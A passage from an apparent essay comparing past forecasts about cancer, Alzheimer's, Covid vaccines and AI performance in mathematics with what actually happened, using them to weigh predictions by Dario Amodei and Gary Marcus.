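The most accurate forecast came from Albert Bourla, who runs Pfizer and had a vaccine to sell. In May 2020 he said that if all went well the company might have a vaccine around the end of October, and on 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. Frazier also had an interest, because his company was developing Covid vaccines that were well behind Pfizer's. Listeners who discounted Bourla because of his motives and trusted the independent experts would have expected the public to wait about five months longer than it did. But Bourla knew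 things about his own trial that the experts did not. Amodei may know more than outsiders about the next version of Claude, but he has no trial of a cancer cure to learn from.

Forecasts about AI in mathematics were even further off. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved 16 months later.

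| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1967: smallpox gone in ten years | World Health Organization | Last natural case ten months late |
| 2003: no suffering or death from cancer by 2015 | Director, National Cancer Institute | Death rate down by about a sixth |
| 2012: Alzheimer's prevented and effectively treated by 2025 | US government | Two drugs that slow it a little |
| June 2020: Covid vaccine for the American public in autumn 2021 | 28 experts, on average | Open to all adults by April 2021 |
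| 2022: 8.6% chance of AI gold in mathematics by the end of 2025 | AI specialists | Gold standard reached in July 2025 |

Six or seven famous cases can't supply a success rate, because people remember the spectacularly wrong forecasts and forget the rest, but they can help explain why forecasts fail. People who doubted AI's ability in mathematics underestimated the software, and the vaccine doubters underestimated how fast a trial could run during a pandemic, with a target that scientists already knew. Von Eschenbach and the Alzheimer's plan underestimated the diseases. Doubting Amodei because AI isn't clever enough repeats the mistake about mathematics. The past cases give much more support to doubting him because nobody knows how to stop Alzheimer's, though a much better researcher might overcome the obstacles that defeated earlier plans.

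The speakers' records are mixed. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay arguing that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was hitting a wall. ChatGPT came out that November. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but most programmers elsewhere were still writing much of their own code. He was nearly right about what the software could do, but he expected it to spread much sooner than it did, and hospitals adopt new methods more slowly than programmers do.
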